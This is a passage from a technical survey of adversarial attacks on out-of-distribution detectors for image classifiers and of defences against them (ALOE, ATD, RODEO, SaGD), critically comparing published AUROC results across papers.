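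The choice of loss hardly matters here. Because p depends on the image only through the weighted sum, the gradient of either loss is a multiple of the gradient of that sum, and the attack uses only the sign. Unless rounding makes the multiple exactly zero, the attack directly pushes the detector's score up or down.

One mismatch remains, because Algorithm 2 leaves out the detector's input shift. Chen and colleagues chose that shift from values between 0 and 0.004, so it could be as large as the attacker's smallest budget. An attack that included it might do more damage than these AUROCs show, in per cent:

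| Training data | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.53 | 32.54 | 5.90 | 1.05 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.85 | 17.92 | not tested | not tested |
| Traffic signs | 98.29 | 70.45 | 26.37 | 7.82 |

The Mahalanobis score is four points ahead of ODIN on CIFAR-10 at one grey level, but level with ODIN and OE at two. On the traffic signs, it does slightly worse than MSP at one grey level, so using features instead of softmax outputs does not reliably protect against the attack.

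An attacker doesn't need gradients. In *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022) ran a black-box attack, which uses only the detector's score for each submitted image. They changed each pixel value of an outlier by at most 0.01, or about 2.5 grey levels, over 20,000 small steps, and left the CIFAR-10 images unchanged. Besides the Mahalanobis detector, they tested three others that had nearly perfect results on house numbers. SSD measures Mahalanobis distance to clusters of features learned without labels, CSI combines several measures computed from such features, and SNGP gives the network a last layer meant to be sensitive to distance from the training data.

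| Detector | House numbers, clean | House numbers, attacked | Faces, clean | Faces, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 99.3 | 58.1 | 79.6 | 3.5 |
| SSD | 98.9 | 19.9 | 78.0 | 23.1 |
| SNGP | 99.4 | 9.6 | 88.2 | 0.7 |
| CSI | 99.8 | 63.0 | 89.0 | 46.3 |

Yoon and colleagues note that a white-box attack should be stronger, so these AUROCs are upper limits. The Mahalanobis row also shows that testing on a single outlier set can mislead. The detector stayed above chance on house numbers, but on faces it ranked almost every pair backwards.

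### Large pretrained models

The networks discussed so far were fairly small. Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, tested ViT-L/16, a large Vision Transformer that was extensively pretrained and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. The task was to distinguish CIFAR-100 images from CIFAR-10 images, which differ only in what they show. On clean images, the Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of 97.98%, above the roughly 96% that Fort gives for humans.

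Fort then took 128 CIFAR-10 images and moved each one along the sign of the gradient of the detector's own score, for 30 steps of 0.0003. The CIFAR-100 images stayed clean, so this is a one-sided outlier attack. Fort repeated it for each score, and also for CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. The results at 1/255, the one strength for which Fort gives exact figures, were as follows:

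| Score | AUROC, clean | AUROC, attacked |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 94.28 | 27.48 |
| Mahalanobis | 97.98 | 41.33 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 97.11 | 71.84 |
| CLIP | 94.68 | below 10 |

An attack with this budget can probably do more damage than Fort measured. Fort recorded the score and the largest pixel change after each step and interpolated to 1/255, instead of clipping the perturbation as PGD does. A pixel value whose gradient never changes sign reaches 1/255 after about 13 steps. Values whose gradients did change sign have moved less by then, and PGD would have kept changing them within the limit.

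The relative Mahalanobis distance was the most robust of the four. It subtracts a second distance from the first:

relative distance to class k = distance to class k − distance to the whole training set

The second distance treats all the training images as one group, regardless of class. A perturbation that changes both distances equally doesn't change their difference, which may be why the score resists the attack better, though Fort didn't test this explanation. The advantage shrank on easier outliers. With house numbers in place of CIFAR-10, AUROC fell to 43.22% for the relative distance and 34.47% for the ordinary one.

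Averaging the scores of two networks helped too. The second network, R50+ViT-L/32, combines a convolutional network with a transformer, and both took images of 224 × 224 pixels instead of the 384 × 384 used above. Again at 1/255:

| Network | Mahalanobis, clean | Mahalanobis, attacked | Relative, clean | Relative, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | 97.72 | 56.14 | 96.92 | 69.82 |
| R50+ViT-L/32 | 96.95 | 54.94 | 97.09 | 68.53 |
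| Average of both | 97.91 | 68.67 | 97.69 | 78.64 |

The attack followed the gradient of the averaged score, so the gain doesn't come from leaving one of the networks out of the attack. The best combination still lost 19 AUROC points (the paper reports a loss of 9.05, but its own AUROCs give 19.05). Without exact figures for larger budgets, it's hard to say whether these measures do more than raise the perturbation needed for the collapse by about one grey level.

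Image size made the largest difference. CIFAR images are 32 × 32 pixels, and Fort enlarged them to 384 × 384, which gave the attacker 442,368 values to change instead of 3,072. When Fort made the attacker work on the small image and enlarged it afterwards, AUROC at 1/255 fell only to 93.11% for the Mahalanobis score and 90.13% for the relative Mahalanobis score. The network was the same, but the attacker could no longer add patterns finer than one original pixel.

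When the attacker could change only 3,072 values, as in the earlier CIFAR attacks, this large model withstood changes of one grey level far better than Chen and colleagues' DenseNet did. The larger model may have helped, but part of the gap must come from the attacks, since Chen and colleagues perturbed both in-distribution and out-of-distribution images. Fort's low-resolution result also rests on only 32 attacked images. A system that takes ordinary photographs at 384 × 384 lets the attacker change all 442,368 values, so the headline AUROC of 41.33% is more relevant to it.

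### Detectors that use language

CLIP did worst in Fort's test. It places images and texts in a common space and measures how similar they are. Fort scored each image by its similarity to the best-matching CIFAR-100 class name minus its similarity to the best-matching CIFAR-10 class name. This score uses the outliers' class names, which few deployed systems have in advance, yet under attack it still ranked more than nine in ten inlier-outlier pairs in the wrong order.

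Newer detectors don't need the outliers' names. *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection* (Lee, Cao and colleagues, 2025) studies a common design that compares the image with prompts for the known classes, such as "a photo of a dog", and with general prompts, such as "an unrelated object". The score is the exponential of the image's similarity to the best-matching class prompt, divided by the sum of the exponentials for all prompts.

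That is a softmax probability in which the prompts act as classes. An attacker who has the weights could therefore pick a class prompt and raise its probability with the same targeted cross-entropy loss that works against MSP. Lee and colleagues found that these detectors tolerate common image noise but are very sensitive to the wording of the prompts. Tolerance to noise is weak evidence that they would resist the attack, since ordinary classifiers can have it too.

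White-box access is a realistic assumption for CLIP. *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer* (2026), on defending CLIP at inference time, notes that the weights of such models are public even where their defences are private. But the attack it considers raises the loss on the image's true label and doesn't involve an OOD score. Fort's 2022 result still seems to be the most direct evidence on how well a vision-language OOD detector resists attack, but it covers only 128 attacked images and one pair of datasets.

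### The baselines in a 2025 comparison

More recent figures for many scores appear in Li, Chang and Chen (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, who compared their own defence with undefended detectors. They used ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, six outlier sets and a budget of 8/255, with ten steps of 2/255. Among the detectors were KNN+, which measures the distance to the k-th nearest training image in feature space, ViM, which adds an extra logit computed from the features, and ASH, which prunes and rescales the network's activations. The table gives some of their results under PGD:

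| Detector | AUROC, clean | AUROC, PGD | FPR95, clean | FPR95, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 91.12 | 55.22 | 42.51 | 92.93 |
| ViM | 92.98 | 60.59 | 29.17 | 91.65 |
| Mahalanobis | 96.84 | 73.58 | 17.46 | 75.03 |
| ASH | 94.08 | 78.45 | 27.53 | 71.31 |
| KNN+ | 96.59 | 78.50 | 18.06 | 77.52 |

These AUROCs are surprisingly high for an attack budget of eight grey levels. When Stoica and colleagues used PGD to attack ODIN's score directly, with the same budget and network design, ODIN's AUROC fell below 25%, even though they attacked only one side at a time. Li and colleagues say they attack both sides, which should lower the AUROC further.

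The likely reason is the attacks' objective. Li and colleagues used PGD and four other attacks from TorchAttacks, a standard toolbox of attacks designed to change the classifier's label, and they describe no loss aimed at the OOD score. That objective makes no sense for an outlier, since none of the ten labels is correct. The attack may raise or lower the outlier's score, depending on which label it moves away from. The 78.50% for KNN+ is therefore best read as its AUROC under a large perturbation that wasn't designed to fool it.

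The results for ODIN, ViM and an entropy score also need caution, because they are identical to two decimals under PGD and FAB, an attack that searches for the smallest change that alters the label. Two such different attacks should hardly ever produce results that match this closely. Li and colleagues list the energy score as a baseline but give no CIFAR-10 result for it. Under Stoica and colleagues' attacks aimed at the score, energy did about as badly as MSP and ODIN.

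### Attacking the classifier and asking whether the detector notices

Lorenz and colleagues perturbed ID images until the classifier mislabelled them, then checked whether each of 16 detectors gave the perturbed images lower scores than clean ones. This test is easy to confuse with an attack on a detector, but the attack ignored the detector and the test included no outliers in the usual sense. An AUROC of 100% means that every attacked image scored below every clean one.

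These are some of their results on ImageNet with a ResNet-50. PGD and FGSM both had a budget of 4/255, which FGSM uses in a single full-size step. DeepFool has no fixed budget and looks for the smallest change to the image that changes the predicted class.

| Detector | PGD | FGSM | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 4.08 | 70.45 | 60.76 |
| Energy | 0.12 | 74.42 | 63.79 |
| KNN | 55.74 | 68.43 | 58.09 |
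| Relative Mahalanobis | 95.23 | 73.33 | 65.11 |
| Mahalanobis | 99.95 | 52.93 | 49.18 |

MSP's 4.08% reflects the false confidence that such attacks create, since PGD keeps raising the classifier's loss after the label has changed. This probably also moves the features far from the training data, which allows the Mahalanobis distance to detect them.

PGD's loss didn't include the Mahalanobis distance, so nothing in the attack kept the features near a class average. The 99.95% therefore doesn't show that the Mahalanobis detector resists attack. An attacker who knew about the detector would add its score to the loss, as Song and colleagues did against ODIN and OE. When Chen and colleagues attacked the Mahalanobis score directly, the detector failed at a quarter of the budget, though on a smaller network and a different dataset.

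Lorenz and colleagues' own results support the same conclusion. DeepFool changed the label of every image. The Mahalanobis score could not distinguish the altered images from clean ones, even though DeepFool stopped once it had crossed the boundary between two classes and did nothing further to avoid detection.

Lorenz and colleagues state that they test attacks on the classifier. Their proposed series of detector tests starts with these attacks and ends with adaptive attacks. They include the last stage for completeness, not as the goal of OOD detection. However, for a system that faces a deliberate attacker, the last stage matters most.

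### Is an attacked photograph still in-distribution?

Whether the Mahalanobis detector's 99.95% counts as a success or a failure depends on what the detector is for. If a slightly perturbed photograph of a dog is still an ID image, a detector that rejects it has made an error. On that view, PGD carried out a nearly perfect inlier attack on the Mahalanobis detector without targeting it, and MSP, at 4.08%, succeeded.

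Li and colleagues agree with Chen and colleagues that such images are ID, and object that earlier work causes needless alarms by treating them as OOD. In Chen and colleagues' test with classifier attacks at 1/255, ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector rejected few of the images, as did MSP. On CIFAR-10, ODIN rejected 4.02% and the Mahalanobis detector 7.13%. On CIFAR-100, ODIN rejected 0.74%, the Mahalanobis detector 4.29%, and MSP 0.06%.

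This is weak evidence for their view. Lorenz and colleagues' Mahalanobis score separated nearly all attacked images from clean ones on another network at four times the perturbation budget, so detectors may miss most attacked images only when the perturbations are very small. Using detectors to decide what counts as ID is also somewhat circular in a paper that shows how unreliable they are. The definition of ID is a better argument, because if what an image shows decides whether it is ID, detector scores cannot make an attacked image of a dog OOD.

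Other work aims to detect attacked images. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) describes a detector that learns how similar clean images are to a set of prompts, then flags images that depart from this pattern. It needs no knowledge of the attack or the classifier. This goal is also reasonable, since an operator would rather have the system reject a mislabelled stop sign than act on it.

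Lorenz and colleagues take a position in between. They accept that attacked images are altered versions of ID data, but count it as a weakness when a detector fails to flag them. To reconcile these views, they add to Chen and colleagues' definition the condition that the classifier's attention map, which shows the parts of the image that most affect its decision, must differ between the clean and the attacked image. As a formal condition, this excludes very little, because almost any change to the pixels alters the map slightly. DeepFool, which fooled the classifier every time, often left the map nearly unchanged.

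Much of the disagreement disappears once the two jobs are separated. One is to decide whether the image shows a known class, and the other is to decide whether the classifier's label is safe to use. For an attacked stop sign, they give these verdicts:

| What the system does | Judged as OOD detection | Judged as error detection |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts it as a stop sign | correct | correct |
| Accepts it as another sign | correct, but the classifier is wrong | failure |
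| Rejects it | failure | correct |

### Why catching attacked images is hard

Many researchers have tried to detect attacked images rather than label them correctly. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) re-examined ten such detectors and found that many failed even when the attacker didn't know which defence was in use. The properties the detectors relied on were not inherent to attacked images.

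Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gave a general reason. Call a system robust on an image at distance ε if it labels the clean image correctly and, for every perturbation up to ε, either gives the right label or rejects. Tramèr proved that any such system can be turned into a classifier that never rejects and is robust at ε/2. Given a possibly attacked image, the new classifier works like this:

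1. Run the original system. If it accepts the image, use its label.
2. If it rejects the image, search within ε/2 for any image that it accepts, and use that image's label.

Suppose an attacker has changed an image of a stop sign by at most ε/2. The search looks within ε/2 of the changed image, so anything it finds is at most ε from the clean image. Within that distance, the original system either rejects an image or labels it "stop sign". The search keeps only accepted images, so the label must be correct. It always finds an accepted image because the clean one is within range.

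The classifier is impractical because its second step searches every image within ε/2, which is intractable for a deep network. Tramèr argues that even a slow classifier would be a breakthrough, because nobody knows how to use extra computation to make a classifier more robust. He adds that the main limit seems to be training data, and the construction needs no more of it than the detector did. So a claim of 90% robust detection at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 should surprise us as much as a claim of 90% robust classification at 4/255. The best classifiers of the time reached about 79% robust accuracy without extra data. Tramèr checked 14 published detectors and found that 12 implied classifiers far better than any then known.

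The same check applies to the Mahalanobis result on ImageNet. If 99.95% held against every attack at 4/255, it would imply a classifier with accuracy under attack at 2/255 almost as high as the ResNet-50's 76.19% on clean images. DeepFool's success makes it even less plausible that the result holds against every attack.

Tramèr's theorem doesn't directly cover OOD detection as Chen and colleagues define it, where outliers have no correct label and the detector must accept attacked ID images. But that task is already a form of robust classification with two classes, ID and OOD. The detector must stay correct under every perturbation within the budget ε, and it can't abstain.

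A single accept-or-reject decision also cannot serve both OOD detection and error detection when the classifier is vulnerable to attack. If an attack changes the prediction from "stop sign" to "speed limit", OOD detection requires the system to accept the image, while error detection requires it to reject the image. The system can meet both requirements only if the classifier still predicts "stop sign".

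## How much protection does adversarial training with outliers give?

Adversarial training with outliers gives partial protection. On CIFAR-10, a detector trained this way keeps an AUROC of 91% when the attacker can change each pixel value by one grey level. At eight grey levels, the best methods average about 70%, but their AUROC falls below 50% when the outliers closely resemble the training images.

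### Why a robust classifier is not enough

Adversarial training is the standard way to help a classifier label images correctly under attack. At each training step, PGD perturbs the training images to raise the classification loss, and the optimizer then updates the network's weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. This training includes no outliers, so it does not directly control the network's behaviour near them.

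The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier that Sehwag and colleagues attacked from ImageNet pictures was a Wide ResNet trained with a budget of 8/255. They also attacked it from other starting images with the same budget. The table shows how often it gave the label the attacker wanted, in per cent:

| Starting images | Random target | Least likely class as target |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 22.9 | 5.1 |
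| Gaussian noise | 87.9 | 7.1 |
| VOC12 | 54.9 | 11.3 |
| Internet photographs | 46.3 | 12.2 |
| ImageNet | 44.9 | 4.9 |
| MNIST | 5.1 | 0.0 |

Against an ordinary network, the attack succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image, so adversarial training cut its success rate by more than three quarters. However, the attack still succeeded 87.9% of the time when it started from noise.

Part of this gap exists because the network started out less confident on noise. Its average confidence was 0.93 on clean CIFAR-10 images and 0.52 on clean noise, so an attack on noise has less confidence to remove. Starting confidence can't explain the whole gap, because handwritten digits were the hardest images to attack even though confidence on them was 0.81, lower than on CIFAR-10.

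The least likely class was hard to reach even from noise, but this offers little protection. If random targets are drawn uniformly from the nine classes the network didn't predict, one in nine is the least likely class. For the average success rate to reach 87.9%, attacks on the other eight classes must have succeeded about 98% of the time, so an attacker who can choose the class would rarely fail.

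Sehwag and colleagues then added a "background" class for outliers and included attacked outliers in the training. With 5,000 ImageNet images as outliers, the success rate of attacks starting from other ImageNet images fell from 44.9% to 7.4%. When the training outliers were 5,000 VOC12 images instead, the same rate fell to 15.8%, so some of the protection carried over to a dataset the network had not seen. Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images fell by at most 1 percentage point with one outlier dataset and by 3.1 points with four.

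### How ALOE trains on both kinds of image

ALOE, short for adversarial learning with inlier and outlier exposure, is the defence that Chen and colleagues proposed alongside their attack. It keeps OE's two losses but applies each to the worst perturbation that PGD can find. Training chooses the network's weights to minimise

average over ID images of [max over δ in B(x, ε) of −log p(correct class)] + λ · average over outliers of [max over δ in B(x, ε) of H(U; p)]

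where the probabilities p come from the perturbed image x + δ. As in OE, λ is 0.5 and the outliers come from 80 Million Tiny Images.

Both terms of this objective limit how far an attacker can move MSP. If the first loss stays at or below 0.2 for every permitted perturbation of an ID image, the correct class always has a probability of at least exp(−0.2), or about 0.82, so MSP can't fall below that. With a ten-class classifier, the second loss has a minimum of 2.30. If it stays at or below 2.67 for every permitted perturbation of an outlier, MSP can't rise above about 0.5.

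These limits hold only for images on which training has actually lowered the worst-case loss. PGD may miss the worst perturbation, and the network has to generalise to unseen images. For outliers, PGD's search may also weaken as training flattens the outputs, because of the flat spot at uniform output described earlier.

Chen and colleagues trained two simpler versions for comparison. ADV is ordinary adversarial training on ID images only, and AOE adds unperturbed outliers. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results in per cent, with MSP as the score. The last column is how often the classifier kept the correct label when a 1/255 attack targeted the label.

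| Training | ID images | Outliers | AUROC, clean | AUROC, 1/255 | AUROC, 4/255 | Label accuracy, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OE | clean | clean | 98.54 | 25.13 | 1.48 | 28.94 |
| ADV | attacked | none | 87.23 | 66.73 | 48.02 | 84.81 |
| AOE | attacked | clean | 97.76 | 78.39 | 59.16 | 78.60 |
| ALOE | attacked | attacked | 98.34 | 91.26 | 75.52 | 84.02 |

ADV has the most robust labels but the weakest detection of the three adversarially trained networks. Attacking the outliers during training, rather than leaving them clean, adds 13 points of AUROC at 1/255 and 16 points at 4/255.

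Adversarial training with outliers reduces performance on clean CIFAR-10 images very little. AUROC is 0.2 points below OE's, and classification accuracy is 93.89%, compared with 94.08% for an ordinary network. On CIFAR-100, it reduces clean performance more and gives less protection. Accuracy falls from 75.26% to 71.62%, clean AUROC is four points below OE's, and AUROC under attack at 1/255 is only 61.20%.

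A deployed detector needs a threshold, and ALOE looks less robust when measured at a single threshold (FPR95) than across all thresholds (AUROC). On CIFAR-10, its FPR95 was 53.99% at a perturbation size of 1/255 and 82.53% at 4/255. Using ODIN's score on the same network lowered these figures to 41.59% and 78.46%. On the traffic signs, ALOE's FPR95 was much lower, at 16.10% even with a perturbation size of 4/255.

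The 4/255 results probably come from separately trained networks. ALOE's AUROC was 73.46% at 3/255 but 75.52% at 4/255. A larger budget permits every perturbation that a smaller one does, so AUROC under a perfect attack on the same network could not rise with the budget. Chen and colleagues also set the number of PGD steps in training according to the budget, which suggests that they trained a new network for each budget. They report clean results only once per method, so it isn't clear how much training at 4/255 reduces performance on clean inputs.

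They evaluated ALOE with Algorithm 1, whose entropy loss meets the same flat spot, so a targeted attack might have lowered the 91.26% further.

### Re-testing the defences at eight grey levels

*Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust*, a 2022 paper from Sharif University of Technology, re-tested several defences. It attacked each detector's own score with a budget of 8/255 and averaged the results over eight outlier datasets.

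A network trained to withstand perturbations of one grey level would probably fail at eight, but that would show little about the training method. The team avoided this problem by training the main group of defences, including ALOE, at eight grey levels (8/255). It compared ATOM separately and does not give the perturbation size used to train it.

ATOM also trains on attacked outliers, but first searches a large collection for the most useful ones. *RODEO* describes this as mining outliers with low anomaly scores, which are the hardest for the detector to distinguish from ID images. Training on these should improve the network more than training on outliers it already rejects easily. However, ATOM was designed to withstand only attacks on outliers.

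The table gives AUROC on CIFAR-10 as a percentage. Helper-based adversarial training (HAT) is a variant of adversarial training meant to lose less clean accuracy. OSAD adds denoising layers and an image-reconstruction task to adversarial training. Neither HAT nor OSAD uses outliers. OpenMax is a score that recalibrates the logits with a statistical model for each class. ATD is the team's own defence.

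| Defence and score | Clean | ID attacked | OOD attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, MSP | 73.5 | 46.2 | 44.2 | 17.4 |
| HAT, MSP | 77.0 | 56.0 | 54.8 | 32.5 |
| HAT, OpenMax | 82.1 | 61.3 | 64.8 | 41.5 |
| OSAD, OpenMax | 82.7 | 54.4 | 55.4 | 25.1 |
| AOE, MSP | 78.0 | 54.4 | 52.7 | 28.5 |
| ALOE, MSP | 84.3 | 66.4 | 53.8 | 28.7 |
| ATOM | 98.3 | 15.6 | 44.7 | 6.7 |
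| ATD | 94.3 | 83.7 | 86.2 | 69.3 |

Every older defence falls below chance when the attacker perturbs both in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs. Several stay above chance when the attacker perturbs only one of the two, which the team considers the more realistic test. At 4/255, HAT with OpenMax still scores 63.3% when both are attacked. The older defences therefore give some protection, but much less than earlier tests suggested.

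The earlier optimism arose partly because OSAD's developers had attacked the classifier's label, not the detector. In the Sharif team's tests on CIFAR-10, OSAD's AUROC was 81.3% under the same kind of attack but fell to 54.4% when the team attacked the detector directly.

ATOM's training protects against attacks on outliers but not on inliers. On CIFAR-100, its AUROC was 72.8% under the outlier attack, almost as high as ATD's 73.9%, but fell to 8.9% under the inlier attack.

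### Was the re-test fair to ALOE?

ALOE did much worse in the re-test than in its original evaluation, even at the same attack budget. With both sides attacked at 4/255, its AUROC was 75.52% in Chen and colleagues' test and 37.3% in the re-test. Both attacks took ten steps of 1/255, so the lower score can't be due to a longer attack.

Even before any attack, the retrained ALOE was weaker than the original, with an AUROC of 84.3% compared with 98.34%. Training at 8/255 probably explains some of this gap, since stronger adversarial training usually lowers performance on clean inputs. The re-test also used different test outliers and attacked MSP directly instead of using Algorithm 1.

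The training outliers may have mattered too. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust* lists Food-101, a collection of food photographs, as its outlier training set, while *RODEO* lists Tiny ImageNet for ALOE and ATD. Both are much narrower than 80 Million Tiny Images, which the original ALOE used. If the retrained ALOE used one of them, it learned from less varied examples.

So the re-test used a fair budget, but it does not measure the best that ALOE could achieve at 8/255. It also gives weaker support for attacking outliers during training, because when both in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs were attacked, ALOE beat AOE by only 0.2 points, and both did worse than HAT, which uses no outliers.

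### ATD generates features instead of images

ATD, the adversarially trained discriminator, separates the detector from the classifier. It has three parts:

1. A network trained with HAT turns each image into features. ATD uses this network without its last layer, the one that produces the logits.
2. A generator turns random numbers into artificial features and tries to make them look like features of ID images.
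3. A discriminator D gives each set of features a score between 0 and 1, where 1 means ID.

The discriminator is trained to maximise

average over ID images of log(lowest D) + α · average over real outliers of log(1 − highest D) + (1 − α) · average over generated features of log(1 − D)

Here "lowest" and "highest" mean the lowest and highest values over the perturbations the budget allows, and α is 0.5. The generator is trained against the last term. As it improves, its artificial features get closer to those of ID images, which gives the discriminator harder examples. The method does not attack these features, because the generator is already trained to fool the discriminator and attacking them as well made detection worse.

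Training on attacked ID images pushes the decision boundary outward, because these images have to stay inside the accepted region, while training on attacked outliers pushes it inward, because they have to stay outside. If the two groups lie close together, the boundary may not be able to keep a margin from both. The weight α sets the balance between the two margins.

Most of ATD's protection seems to come from its robust features. Replacing the HAT network with an ordinarily trained one lowered AUROC under the two-sided attack from 69.3% to 2.9%, while keeping the HAT network but training the discriminator ordinarily lowered it to 51.1%. Generating whole images instead of features gave an AUROC of about 55%, which supports the team's view that features are easier to generate well.

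The attack results look fairly reliable. Replacing 100-step PGD with AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks, lowered AUROC only from 69.3% to 68.8%. Attacks built on other networks and transferred to ATD did much less damage than direct ones, as expected if ATD's gradients are informative, since misleading gradients would weaken direct attacks.

ATD also worked on Tiny ImageNet, a more varied dataset. It kept an AUROC of 63.5% under attacks on both in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs with a budget of 4/255. The best older defence in that test reached 30.9%, and no version of ALOE exceeded 1%.

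### RODEO turns familiar images into outliers

*RODEO*, from an overlapping group of researchers, creates outlier images from the training images themselves. The procedure starts from an image and its label:

1. A word-embedding model finds words whose meanings are close to the label, such as "nail" for "screw". The procedure removes words that are too similar to the label and adds descriptions of damage, such as "broken screw".
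2. The procedure adds noise to the training image, but not enough to erase it completely.
3. A diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, restores the picture. CLIP's measure of how well the image matches the text steers it towards one of the new descriptions.
4. A filter discards the result if CLIP still finds it too similar to the original label.

The resulting image often keeps some of the original's layout and style but shows something else. The second step uses a random amount of noise to add variety, since more noise leads to larger changes.

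Training then treats these images as an extra class. With CIFAR-10, the network has eleven outputs, and adversarial training at 8/255 covers all eleven classes. The detector's score is the output for the extra class, so it doesn't depend on how confident the network is about the other ten. ATD doesn't use MSP either, so both defences protect an OOD detector by replacing its softmax-confidence score.

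### Why outliers should be close and varied

*RODEO* supports its approach with a simple mathematical model. In one dimension, suppose ID inputs are normally distributed around 0 and test outliers around 4, both with a standard deviation of 1. The attacker can move any input by 0.5. The detector learns from training outliers centred at some other distance from 0 and puts its boundary halfway between 0 and that centre.

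| Centre of training outliers | Boundary | Attacked ID inputs rejected | Attacked test outliers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 30.9% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 2 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 8 | 4 | 0.02% | 69.1% |

When the training outliers are far from the ID data, the boundary is too far out and the detector accepts most test outliers. The theorem in *RODEO* shows that, for a small attack budget, this error grows as the training outliers move farther away. When the training outliers are too close, the detector rejects many ID inputs, as the first row shows. This is a good reason to filter out generated images that still match their original label.

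This argument also applies without attacks, since a detector with its boundary at 4 would already accept half of the test outliers. Attacks make the problem worse because they use up whatever margin remains.

Variety in the training outliers matters because test outliers can lie in any direction from the ID inputs. A detector trained only on outliers to the right of the ID inputs learns a boundary only on that side and accepts outliers on the left. If the training outliers surround the ID inputs, the boundary can too. *RODEO* proves that, when the spread within each group is negligible, the worst-case error is 50% if the training outliers form a single cluster and zero if they form clusters all around the ID inputs.

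Real images are far more complicated than normal distributions, so the experiments matter more. In one set of tests, a single class counted as ID and the rest as outliers. The researchers kept the detector the same and changed only its training outliers. The table gives AUROC under a 1,000-step attack in per cent, with a budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits and 2/255 for the medical scans:

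| Training outliers | CIFAR-10 | Handwritten digits | Head scans | Covid-19 scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 15.2 | 11.6 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet photographs | 69.3 | 42.8 | 1.3 | 23.4 |
| *RODEO*'s generated images | 70.2 | 94.6 | 68.6 | 58.3 |

The choice of outliers makes a large difference, but generating them isn't always necessary. On CIFAR-10, ordinary ImageNet photographs did almost as well as generated images, and on CIFAR-100 they did slightly better, at 64.5% against 61.3%. ImageNet contains many pictures similar to those in CIFAR. Generated outliers help most when the in-distribution images are unlike ordinary photographs.

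### What the best defences achieve

*RODEO* also compares four defences on CIFAR-10, attacking both in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs at 8/255 for 1,000 steps. The average AUROCs in its detailed results are 5.1% for ATOM, 27.8% for ALOE, 68.4% for ATD and 69.5% for RODEO. Its summary table gives 24.4% for ATOM and 5.0% for ALOE, but these values seem to be in the wrong rows, since they closely match the detailed results for OSAD and ATOM respectively.

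The comparison between ATD and RODEO is also less close than it looks. The averages for ATD and ALOE cover eight outlier datasets, while RODEO's covers nine, including CIFAR-100, the hardest. Here are some of the individual results, with averages recalculated over all nine:

| Outliers | ATOM | ALOE | ATD | RODEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 19.0 | 18.7 | 92.8 | 88.7 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.0 | 21.8 | 89.3 | 83.1 |
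| LSUN scenes | 1.0 | 50.7 | 68.1 | 85.1 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 3.4 | 20.7 | 46.1 | 46.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.6 | 16.1 | 37.1 | 37.8 |
| Average of all nine | 5.2 | 26.5 | 64.9 | 69.5 |

On the same nine datasets, RODEO leads ATD by almost five points instead of one.

*RODEO* doesn't state what budget its researchers used to train the older defences, but ALOE's clean AUROCs match those from the 2022 re-test on every dataset, so the networks are very probably the same, trained at 8/255. ALOE's average was already 28.7% after ten steps, so the longer attack made little difference.

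The defences work best on outliers that are already easy to distinguish from the training data, and the averages hide how poorly they handle similar ones. Even ATD and RODEO fall below chance against Tiny ImageNet and CIFAR-100, whose photographs differ from those in CIFAR-10 mainly in their subjects. With CIFAR-100 as the training data and CIFAR-10 as the outliers, AUROC was 12.1% for ATD and 29.0% for RODEO.

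*RODEO* also shows that adversarial training lowers AUROC on clean data. With CIFAR-100 as the outliers, its CIFAR-10 detector had a clean AUROC of 83.0% after ordinary training and 75.6% after adversarial training. Under attack, adversarial training raised the AUROC from 0.0% to 37.8%, so well-chosen outliers gave no protection without it.

The researchers who re-tested the older defences also developed ATD, and several of them worked on RODEO. They used stronger attacks on their own methods than the 2022 re-test used on the older ones. But developers may tune their own method more carefully than its rivals, so an independent comparison with equal training data would be valuable.

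### Defences that do not need outlier images

Collecting suitable outliers is difficult, and some newer defences try to do without them. In 2025, Li and colleagues proposed Sharpness-aware Geometric Defense (SaGD), which uses adversarial training on ID images only. They start from the premise that adversarial training tends to produce a "sharp" loss, where a small change in the network's weights can raise the loss a lot. They argue that this makes the network harder to train and its features less useful.

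SaGD uses sharpness-aware minimisation to find weights where the loss is low and stays low for nearby weights. But an attacker changes the image, and a flat loss around the weights doesn't guarantee a stable score around an image, so the case for SaGD rests on its measured results.

The method also arranges the features in two curved spaces. The first is a sphere, where one part of the loss pulls each image towards a reference point for its class and another pushes the reference points apart. The second is hyperbolic, which suits hierarchies better, such as breeds within a species. This arrangement should place outliers far from the compact ID classes.

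SaGD creates its training attacks with a method called Jitter. Jitter first rescales the logits, which makes it easier to attack networks whose logits span a small range. It then adds random noise to the output and changes the image to push the output farther from the correct label.

Li and colleagues report that, compared with ATD, SaGD raises AUROC by 7.47 points on CIFAR-10 and 10.18 points on CIFAR-100, and lowers FPR95 by 14.91 and 17.71 points, respectively. These figures are averages over six conditions (five kinds of attack and one with no attack), so they don't separate protection under attack from any loss of performance on clean images.

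A bigger concern is that Li and colleagues used the same label attacks at 8/255 as for their undefended baselines. Attacks on the detector itself can do more damage. With only ID images attacked at 8/255, ATD's AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 91.8% when the attack targeted the label and 83.7% when it targeted the detector. SaGD may well be more robust than ATD, but showing that would require attacking both detectors' scores directly.

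## Can proofs or averaging over noise make a detector robust?
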